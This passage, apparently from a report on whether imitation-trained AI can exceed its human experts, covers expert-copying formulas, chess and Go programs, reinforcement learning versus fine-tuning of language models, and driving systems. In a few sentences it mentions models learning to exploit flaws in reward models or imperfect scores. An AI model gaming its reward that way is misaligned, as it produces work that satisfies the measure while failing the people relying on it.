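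| Task | People | Formulas fitted to the people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses, set by a hidden rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

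Random weights did better than the fitted formulas on three tasks and worse on two, and equal weights beat both on every task. The exact weights matter little when every weight has the correct sign. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated factors, the sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are reversed.

On most of the tasks, random weights worked at least as well as the experts' own weighting of the evidence, which undercuts the idea that these copies distilled their experts' judgement. The useful human contribution was knowing which factors to record and whether more of each was good or bad. The same kind of knowledge let Syed and Schapire's method beat a bad driver.

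A study of cancer doctors shows the same division of labour. The doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the survival times could predict survival from the coded features. Dawes concludes that experts are much better at picking out information than at combining it.

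Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested the effect of consistency alone. Psychologists had rated 847 candidates for management jobs, in three samples, on seven qualities such as leadership and communication, and had then given each candidate an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings using random positive weights, repeated this 10,000 times, and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' work. When they used the same random weights for every candidate in a run, the formula predicted the supervisors' ratings better than the psychologists' overall ratings did in 77% of runs for the first sample and in all runs for the other two.

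When they instead drew new weights for every candidate, the average correlation fell by about half, from 0.18 to 0.09 in the first sample, from 0.34 to 0.16 in the second and from 0.24 to 0.12 in the third. The psychologists had scored 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13, so in the last two samples their predictions were about as accurate as those made with random weights that changed for each candidate. Each sample pooled ratings from at least 23 psychologists, so some of the inconsistency in how they weighed the evidence may reflect disagreement among them rather than individual psychologists being inconsistent.

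Skilled people sometimes do as well as the formulas that copy them. In a 1976 study, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas fitted to their judgments classified 72% correctly. Goldberg later rescaled the ratios, many of which had a few extreme values, and found that 72% of the formulas then did better than the officers they were fitted to. Dawes points out that one ratio alone, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

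Most of these studies also measure accuracy against other people's judgments. Professors rated the Oregon students, and supervisors rated the managers. If these raters share a prejudice with the experts, it raises the correlations and looks like accuracy.

### Chess models stronger than their teachers

Chess avoids that problem because the rules decide who has won. It is also a harder test of imitation, because a player has to choose among dozens of legal moves, and adding up a few numbers won't identify a good one. A copy therefore has to learn a great deal from its experts to play at all.

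Zhang and colleagues used chess to test their theorem about low-temperature sampling. They used about a billion games that people played on Lichess in 2023 to train three networks similar to language models, which they call ChessFormers. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and the third on players up to 1500. The networks learned to predict each game's written record one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

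Zhang and colleagues rated each network by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A network that produced no legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays the move it considers most probable, the first two networks reached ratings of about 1500. Elsewhere in the paper, the first network's rating is nearer 1450. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% of the points, so the first network would beat the best players in its data fairly easily. It surpassed them only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts.

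To find out where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the first network had played at low temperature. They compared each move it made with 100 moves sampled from its unaltered probabilities for the same position, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Low temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8% to 39.95%. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

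In most positions, lowering the temperature made little difference, but in some it raised the chance of winning by more than five percentage points. This fits how weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably for much of the game and then blundering, each in their own way. Lowering the temperature removes scattered errors like these.

The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger players' moves were too alike. They measured how widely players' choices varied in common positions, and found the most variety in games by players rated up to 1000 and the least in games by players rated up to 1500. They think a player rated 1000 is roughly a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. If so, the stronger players mostly make the same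 mistakes as each other, and a majority vote can't remove those.

This explanation is consistent with the theorem, but three networks are weak evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues could measure variety only in positions that had occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Varied moves also aren't necessarily independent errors, since players may choose different moves for equally good reasons. Both successful networks stopped near 1500, so the limit may come partly from using small networks that play without the board position as input.

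In a simpler experiment, Zhang and colleagues directly controlled how much the experts differed. Five artificial experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a different distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on 10,000 of their answers beat the best expert when the distortions were large enough to make the experts disagree and the model's temperature was low.

Copies of chess players can also serve as stand-ins for them. Before rating the ChessFormers, Zhang and colleagues had to rate Stockfish on the Lichess scale, which they did by having it play several hundred games against Maia. Maia is a family of networks that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, each trained by behavioural cloning on players within a narrow band of ratings, such as 1100 to 1200 or 1900 to 1999. Maia is meant to predict what a person at a given level would play, including mistakes,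 so a version without the blunders would play better but predict less accurately. Anyone who copies an expert has to decide whether to copy the mistakes too. A hospital would want nurses' slips removed from software that rates patients, but would need to keep them in software for studying how nurses go wrong.

### A hundred experts who are mostly wrong

The chess data can't show how independent the players' errors were. Abreu and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the experts. They took a large network of facts based on Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that a language model could not have already learned the answers. They gave each simulated expert its own version of the facts. In the main test, each fact had a 20% chance of being correct in a given expert's version. Otherwise, they replaced the correct entry with a wrong one of the same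 kind, such as a different country.

The experts "wrote" ten million short paragraphs stating what they believed, and Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to imitate them. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. Changing only the temperature, so that the same trained model drew answers from its unaltered learned probabilities, kept its accuracy close to the experts' 20%.

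The gain can be this large because there are many possible wrong answers. For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer. If the other 80 are spread evenly over 40 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about two votes and the right one wins easily. If there were only four wrong answers, each would get about 20 votes, the same as the right one. A nurse choosing among five triage levels has only four wrong options, so a copy would learn nothing from a hundred nurses who were right only 20% of the time.

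In another test, Abreu and colleagues gave the experts specialties. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and made each expert reliable on only a few, so that an expert might know as little as 1% of the facts. They then varied how often the experts wrote about subjects outside their specialties. The model became highly accurate when there were enough experts and they rarely did this. Its accuracy fell as they did it more often, as the theory of skill selection predicts.

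These experiments show that an ordinary language model, trained in the usual way, can do what an ideal learner would do according to the theorems. They can't show how often real data meets the theorems' conditions, because the experimenters made the simulated experts' errors independent.

### Predicting human moves and winning games

The best-known case against relying on imitation comes from the board game Go. DeepMind (2016) reports that in October 2015 its program AlphaGo became the first to defeat a professional player. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one.

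AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to imitate strong human players, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. According to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), the network correctly predicted 57% of the players' moves in games it had not seen. The developers then had it play against versions of itself and adjusted it to favor moves from winning games. The resulting network won 80% of its games against the original imitator.

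The comparison is fairly clean because the two networks had the same design and the second started with everything the first had learned. Learning from wins took the system past plain imitation. Some of the gain may have the same cause as in the chess experiments, since a network that trains to win will also stop making the blunders it copied. Low-temperature sampling could have removed some of those blunders without any reward.

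AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by combining its networks with search. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using one network to suggest which moves to consider and another to estimate who was winning. The imitation network worked better for suggesting moves than the network trained to win, even though it was the weaker player. The developers thought this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the network trained to win concentrated on a single favourite.

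The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random play and learned only by playing itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Before each move, it searched ahead from the current position and usually found a better move than its network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the game's winner. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeated. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion.

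AlphaGo Zero learned partly by imitation, since its network was trained to copy moves using the same kind of loss function as behavioural cloning. But the moves came from the program's own search, which improved as the network did. The level the network could reach by imitation kept rising because the rules of Go supplied new information about which positions win.

The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human data, since the two programs also differed in design. For a closer comparison, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. This network predicted human professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of starting to learn. Past a certain point, then, predicting experts more accurately didn't mean playing better, and imitation training rewards only accurate prediction.

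AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned first from human games and then by playing against other versions of itself. DeepMind reported in 2019 that after the first stage it ranked above 84% of human players. The human games came from roughly the top fifth of players, so AlphaStar was good but still well below the best people it had learned from. After the second stage, it ranked above 99.8% of players. During that stage, DeepMind kept penalising it for straying too far from human play, because trying random actions in StarCraft almost never leads to a workable strategy.

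The imitation networks in Go and StarCraft stayed below the best human players, but systems that started as imitators and then learned from wins surpassed those players. AlphaGo Zero also shows that human demonstrations were helpful but not necessary, at least in Go.

### Passing a weak expert through practice

AlphaGo and AlphaStar learned first by imitation and then from rewards. A system can also decide as it learns whether to keep following the expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a method that does this with incomplete records from an expert who may not be very good.

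The records contain the situations the expert passed through but not the actions the expert took, like a hospital log that lists a patient's blood pressure but not the nurse's changes to the drip. The learner tries actions and records their effects, then uses these to infer which actions the expert took. It also receives a reward from the task. Throughout training, it compares its own results with the quality of the expert's guidance. It favours the expert's choices while the expert seems to do better, and relies on its own experience once it estimates that it can do better alone.

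The method earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learning program that had no expert to learn from. That figure measures how much the demonstrations helped, not how far the method surpassed the demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also report that the method could surpass a suboptimal expert, while earlier methods that learned from the same kind of record could not.

A second version handles an expert who can do things the learner can't. In one example, the expert moves up, down and sideways on a grid while the learner can only move diagonally, so the learner can't copy any of the expert's steps. Instead, the learner looks for later situations that both can reach and finds its own way to them. This version learned up to 64% faster than the programs it was compared with. A surgical robot with fewer degrees of freedom than a surgeon's hand would face the same difficulty,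 and strict imitation wouldn't help it.

Both versions assume that the learner and the expert have the same goal and that the task supplies a reward.

### Clear scores and free practice

Every system in this section that went far beyond skilled humans did so in a game. One advantage games have over most work is a score that nobody disputes. A program that wins at Go has done what its developers wanted. Triage has only measures that approximate how urgently a patient needs care, and a program trained to maximise one of them would learn to exploit its flaws. Developers of language models face the same problem when they try to reward good answers.

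The score also lets researchers see when a copy has outperformed the expert it copied. A chess program can be tested against any opponent with a clear result, but for many patients nobody ever learns which rating was right.

The other advantage is practice that requires only computing time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. An emergency department with 100,000 visits a year would need 49 years to reach that many visits. Go also lets a program search ahead because the rules determine exactly what position follows each move, whereas no such rules determine how a patient will respond to a drug.

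Game records are also unusually complete. The list of moves in a chess game determines the whole position, so even a network given only the moves has all the information the players had. Triage files, by contrast, can omit things the staff could see, such as a patient's pallor, and a copy trained on those files lacks that information.

The older studies of clinicians and committees are closer to ordinary work in these respects. Their formulas had no score to learn from and no chance to practise, and their accuracy, measured as a correlation, was typically a few hundredths higher than that of the people they copied. Simulated patients would let a copy practise, but somebody would have to build the simulator from what doctors already know, and a policy trained in it could become very good at treating simulated patients without becoming as good at treating real ones.

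## Language models trained on demonstrations and then on rewards

AlphaGo learned to predict human moves before it learned from the results of its own games. Developers train most language models in the same order, first on demonstrations and then on rewards, but the tasks range from school arithmetic to medical advice, and only some of these have a clear outcome like a win or a loss.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

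In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of human text. This is the cloning objective again, with everyone who wrote the text as the expert. Pre-training supplies most of the model's knowledge, but the "base model" it produces continues text instead of answering questions. If the text describes a patient's symptoms, the model may continue with a diagnosis or with a second patient's symptoms, because its training data contains both kinds of continuation.

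Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on demonstrations of good answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. If the expert answered question $x$ with $y^*$, the reward for an answer $y$ is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The numerator is 1 if the answer matches the expert's word for word and 0 otherwise, so an equally good answer in different words gets no reward. The denominator makes the reward for a match largest when the model gave the expert's answer a low probability.

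The last stage is reinforcement learning, where the reward can come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Verma says fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and training against a checking program teaches judgement.

Many developers use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

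$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before training on this kind of reward can make it do so reliably, which is one reason to start with imitation.

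### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model may need greater abilities than the people whose writing it predicts. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and put the product, 8,633, first. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 before the primes, so it has to factorise the number to predict what comes next. With much larger primes, multiplying stays easy but factorising becomes extremely hard.

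Ordinary documents contain milder versions of the same problem. A nurse can copy a patient's potassium level of 6.8 from the laboratory report, but a model predicting that figure from the first half of the nurse's note would have to infer the likely level from the symptoms and drugs. A better guess always gets a better training score, so the model can keep improving after it surpasses the nurse's skill.

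This is a good argument against the idea that the training objective itself limits models to human ability. But a task can require a skill that training never produces. Yudkowsky doesn't expect models to factorise large numbers, and a model that can't will spread its probability over many possible answers. A model may also learn a skill without using it in its predictions. If a model that had learned to infer potassium levels were asked to predict a nurse's triage rating, it would still give the rating the nurse would give, mistakes included. Something else has to make the model use what it knows to get the rating right, and a reward could do that.

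### Sutton's case against systems without goals

*The Father of Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers a talk Richard Sutton gave in Shanghai in July 2026. Sutton defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour. He argued that language models learn to imitate people, but that without a goal or a reward they cannot judge whether their own actions were good or bad, or check whether what they say is true.

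He also argued that this way of training is running out of material. Developers have used up many of the best sources of human text, and passing knowledge from people to machines doesn't create new knowledge. He wants systems to learn from their own actions and the results, because the supply of this data grows as the systems become more capable. His examples of such systems were AlphaGo and AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical statements.

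The point about judging actions is right for the cloning formula, which has no term for results. It is much weaker against models also trained with reinforcement learning. Both of Sutton's examples also began with human data, AlphaGo with human games and AlphaProof with a pre-trained language model. His further claim that current systems can't discover knowledge for themselves was already out of date when he made it, because a language model had settled a well-known open problem in mathematics two months earlier.

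### Reasoning learned without demonstrations

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known attempt to do without demonstrations. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, argues that training on human reasoning caps a model's performance at the level of the examples and keeps it from finding better methods that people don't use. The company therefore applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without fine-tuning it first. A program rewarded correct final answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and also rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but it didn't assess the reasoning itself.

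Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers in 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised this to 86.7%. Both scores after training are well above the average human competitor's. The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although no one had given it demonstrations of this.

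The experiment shows that a model can learn to reason well without the fine-tuning stage. It is weaker evidence that demonstrations impose a cap, because it doesn't compare R1-Zero with the same base model fine-tuned on human solutions and then given the same rewards. R1-Zero had also learned from a huge amount of human text in pre-training, which presumably included many worked solutions.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so the company brought demonstrations back for a second model, DeepSeek-R1. It trained the model first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then on rewards, then on selected answers, and finally on rewards again. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the answers easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy.

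### Fine-tuning and rewards under new rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model, then gave one copy more fine-tuning and another copy reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computing. One task was to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24, and the other was to follow directions through city streets. They then tested both copies on altered versions of the tasks. For example, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

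| What changed in the test | Before | After rewards | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the face cards | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| "Left" and "right" instead of compass directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Red cards instead of black ones, shown as images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities instead of New York, shown as images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The second row gives the share of individual steps that were correct. One would expect a score of 1.3% from a model that keeps answering "northeast" when the rules allow only "left" and "right". The model had copied the demonstrators' answers without learning to read the rule that produced them.

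Fine-tuning was still necessary in this study. When Chu and colleagues trained a model on the card game with rewards but without fine-tuning first, every run failed because the base model's responses rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to score. Rewards also failed to restore the performance of a model that had already had too much fine-tuning. R1-Zero learned from rewards without fine-tuning, but it started from a much stronger base model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research that fits this pattern: fine-tuning before rewards helps weak models and can harm strong ones.

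Later work attributes much of the gap to the demonstrations. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) finds that models keep applying the rule they were trained on largely because every demonstration comes with the same instructions. Varying the instructions let fine-tuned models follow new ones, and adding worked reasoning helped them with harder problems, such as larger puzzles. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tasks. A hospital that wants its triage model to handle a revised scale would therefore benefit from including records made under several scales, along with the nurses' reasoning.

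Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also point to the amount of data. In a typical comparison, reinforcement learning generates eight answers to each question, while fine-tuning uses only one. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per question did worse. Fine-tuning on as many correct answers as the model had produced during reinforcement learning, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding 98,000 answers with wrong results closed it, perhaps because many of them contained sound intermediate steps.

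Fine-tuning on the best mixture beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of the answers in that mixture came from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The study is good evidence that imitation can transmit good solutions found through reinforcement learning, including rare methods that appear only in large sets of answers. It provides little evidence about how far a model could get by copying people who worked without help from reinforcement learning.

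### Whether rewards add ability or only reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that rewards mostly make a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts is

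$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, while a reward-trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate is 6% for the base model and 45% for the reward-trained model. With 200 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the reward-trained model solves only the first.

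Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Rewarded models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but base models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. In these tests, training on a stronger model's answers expanded the set of problems a model could solve, but training on rewards did not.

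Two later studies support them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the versions they started from. When answer length was tightly limited, most of the change came from whether the model finished within the limit. When there was enough room, the rewarded models were right more often on problems the originals could already solve. Problems that the original had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a rewarded model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up.

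Even if rewards did only this, they could correct a mistake that the expert usually makes, which low-temperature sampling can't. Suppose a model copies the nurse who sends only three in ten men with back pain to level 2. Low-temperature sampling would remove those level 2 ratings, even if they were right. Rewarding the right level would make them more common instead, and could bring accuracy on these men close to 100%. Also, the limit that Yue and colleagues describe is what the base model can do over many attempts, and their results don't show that this stops at what a human expert can do.

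Other experiments suggest that rewards can extend the range. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language in which fixed rules replace short strings of letters with single letters. They knew everything in its training data and could check its every step. They then set problems that were too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit. The base model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems in 1,024 attempts, and none from the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the network solved the hard problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge rules. For example, given rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a", a step that appeared nowhere in its training data.

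A second copy of the network, trained to imitate its own successful attempts, improved faster at first than the copy trained by reinforcement learning, but then stalled. A successful attempt may contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and a network that imitates the attempt learns that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it makes the steps that are common in them less likely.

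These problems were hard only because of the length limit, so Yang might attribute much of the gain to finishing within it. But the merged rules were new to the network, and Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained an ordinary language model to simplify logic circuits.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They pre-trained a small model on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations and then rewarded it on problems of different lengths. No amount of reward improved its pass@128 on problems of up to 10 operations, because it could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Rewarding it on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve only occasionally, improved its results on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. On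 this account, Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they tested popular kinds of mathematics and programming that pre-training had already covered well.

The model also needed some earlier exposure to a type of problem before rewards could help with it. Rewards didn't help with a type of story problem that made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, but 1% was enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports something similar for problems that chain several calculations together. A model that had seen demonstrations of two-calculation chains learned from rewards to solve chains of three to five. Without those demonstrations, it gained nothing from rewards, even though it could do each calculation separately.

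Results from more practical tasks are mixed in the way this account predicts. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications for computer programs. Within 256 attempts, the fine-tuned version solved 85.7% of the problems and the version trained with rewards solved 96.3%. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same questions, one with rewards and the other by imitating an expert. On questions where the model needed the result of one search to choose the next, the copy trained with rewards gained a net four problems and the imitating copy lost four. On plain reasoning, the rewards had no effect.

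*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which training on rewards brought no clear improvement. The model used simple web pages by clicking and typing. After fine-tuning, it completed 27 of 55 test episodes. After the best of 18 versions of reinforcement learning, it completed 29, a difference that could easily be chance. Larger training steps made the model worse, in some runs reducing its success to zero.

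The same procedure raised success from 20% to 42% on ten other tasks. Gan and colleagues had chosen tasks on which the model did better when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most probable one. In drawing a line, for instance, the most probable action never worked but sampled actions worked more than half the time, so there were successes for rewards to reinforce. In a separate pilot, training on expert demonstrations raised a base model's success from 50% to 80%, while rewards added nothing. The pilot had only 30 test episodes, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the other results because demonstrations can supply an action that the model would never have tried.

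### How the results compare with human experts

Unlike these experiments, GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025, compares models with skilled people at their own jobs. Professionals in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and engineers, wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals in the same field then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

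A model that does this well outperforms the typical professional on the tasks in the test, but not necessarily the best one, since each comparison is with a single person's work and ties count in the model's favour. The tasks also come with full written instructions, whereas in practice a nurse has to decide what to ask and whom to examine. The judges are professionals too, and may not recognise an answer that is better than their own.

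Mathematics gives clearer evidence because a proof is either valid or not. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The problem had been open until then, so no expert's demonstration could have contained the answer. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis of the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most, counted 32 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

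These systems have exceeded human experts in the two most demanding senses, by outperforming the best person and by finding something no expert knew. They began by imitating human text, so starting with imitation doesn't limit a system to human performance.

These mathematical results are not evidence that imitation alone could have produced them. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models since 2024, and mathematics suits that method because a program can check many answers and some whole proofs. The systems can also search on a scale that no mathematician could. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though credit for the method is in dispute. To isolate the effect of imitation, someone would have to give the same problems and computing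 time to a model that had never been trained on rewards, and use no checker to pick out its best attempts.

### Work that nobody can score

Much of the work people want to delegate can't be checked automatically, as a mathematical proof can. No program can check whether advice to a worried patient was wise, and the patient's later health is a poor measure because it depends on many other things. Developers have several substitutes for a reliable score, all of which bring human judgement, or a model's imitation of it, back into training.

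The usual substitute for a program that scores answers is a reward model, which learns from comparisons between answers. To build one for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare each pair of answers four times, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It used learned rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training with them taught the model to exploit their flaws. It continued to use programs to score answers in mathematics, coding and logic.

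With a reward model, the system is limited by how well the experts can recognise the best answer instead of how well they can produce it, and recognising it is often easier. The robot operators who couldn't carry a plate of tomatoes without spilling them could still say what was going wrong. A group of senior doctors might likewise prefer advice that none of them would have thought of. But if they all mistake a torn aorta for a strained back, they will prefer the reassuring answer, and a reward model trained on their preferences will score that answer higher.

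Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model for resembling an expert at each step. They divide an expert's solution into steps, show the model the first few, and ask it to think and then write the next one. The reward is

$$R=\frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the amount of text that the model's step shares with the expert's and $T$ is the combined length of the two. If the expert's step is 10 characters long, the model's is 8, and 6 of them match, the reward is $12/18$, or about 0.67. The model can reason as it likes beforehand, since only the step itself counts.

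Rewarding a model for matching an expert's steps gives it something to learn from even when it never reaches a correct final answer, a case in which GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward fails. Deng and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on 1,000 hard mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, rewards for correct answers helped slightly, and rewards for matching the expert's steps helped considerably more. The method could suit a hospital that has detailed records of how good clinicians proceed but no trustworthy measure of results.

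This training also makes the expert the standard again, because only a step identical to the expert's gets the full score, and a better step would score lower for being different. Deng and colleagues got their best results by following this training with rewards for correct answers. That second stage is possible in mathematics, but there is no set of correct answers for checking advice to patients.

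## Cars and robots that learned from human operators

Driving and handling objects are easier to score than medical advice, but harder to score than mathematics. Nobody has written a complete measure of good driving, but collisions are easy to detect. Engineers have trained systems to imitate human drivers since about 1990, and they soon found that recordings of human driving lacked information the systems needed.

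### Recoveries that good drivers don't demonstrate

ALVINN, a small neural network built at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a converted Chevrolet van using a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. Its first version learned from 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. If those roads curved less than the real one, the network handled sharp bends poorly. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned by copying a person's steering while the person drove.

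A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network would get no examples of how to return there after drifting. This is the problem of growing errors that Ross and Bagnell later analysed mathematically. To solve it, Pomerleau's software shifted each camera image sideways, in seven steps of 25 centimetres to the left and seven to the right. The 14 extra pictures showed the road as it would look from an off-centre van, and the software adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each one.

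Long straight stretches caused another problem, because a run of similar images could make the network forget how to take bends. Pomerleau kept a varied pool of 200 images and mostly discarded the ones the network already handled well. After about five minutes of training on a person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. It had copied only the person's steering, so the person's speed didn't limit how fast it could drive.

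Pomerleau used geometry to calculate the examples of recovery, since the driver never demonstrated any. With DAgger, the driver would have said what to do in each off-centre position. Calculating the answer works only when the engineer already knows what the right correction is.

### Sixty days of driving

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tried cloning on a much larger scale at the driverless-car company Waymo, using nearly 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. They also made the task easier by requiring the network only to choose a path. Other software turned the sensor readings into an overhead map of the road, traffic lights and nearby vehicles, and a separate controller worked the steering and brakes.

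The model trained only to copy human drivers handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes. But in simulated tests with a car parked at the roadside, it hit the car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. In another 20 tests, it approached a bend off centre and pointing the wrong way, and it never recovered.

Bansal and colleagues also had to prevent a form of causal confusion. The network could learn to use the car's earlier braking, rather than the stop sign, as its cue to stop, but the car wouldn't already be braking when the network itself was driving. They therefore hid the car's past movements in half the training examples.

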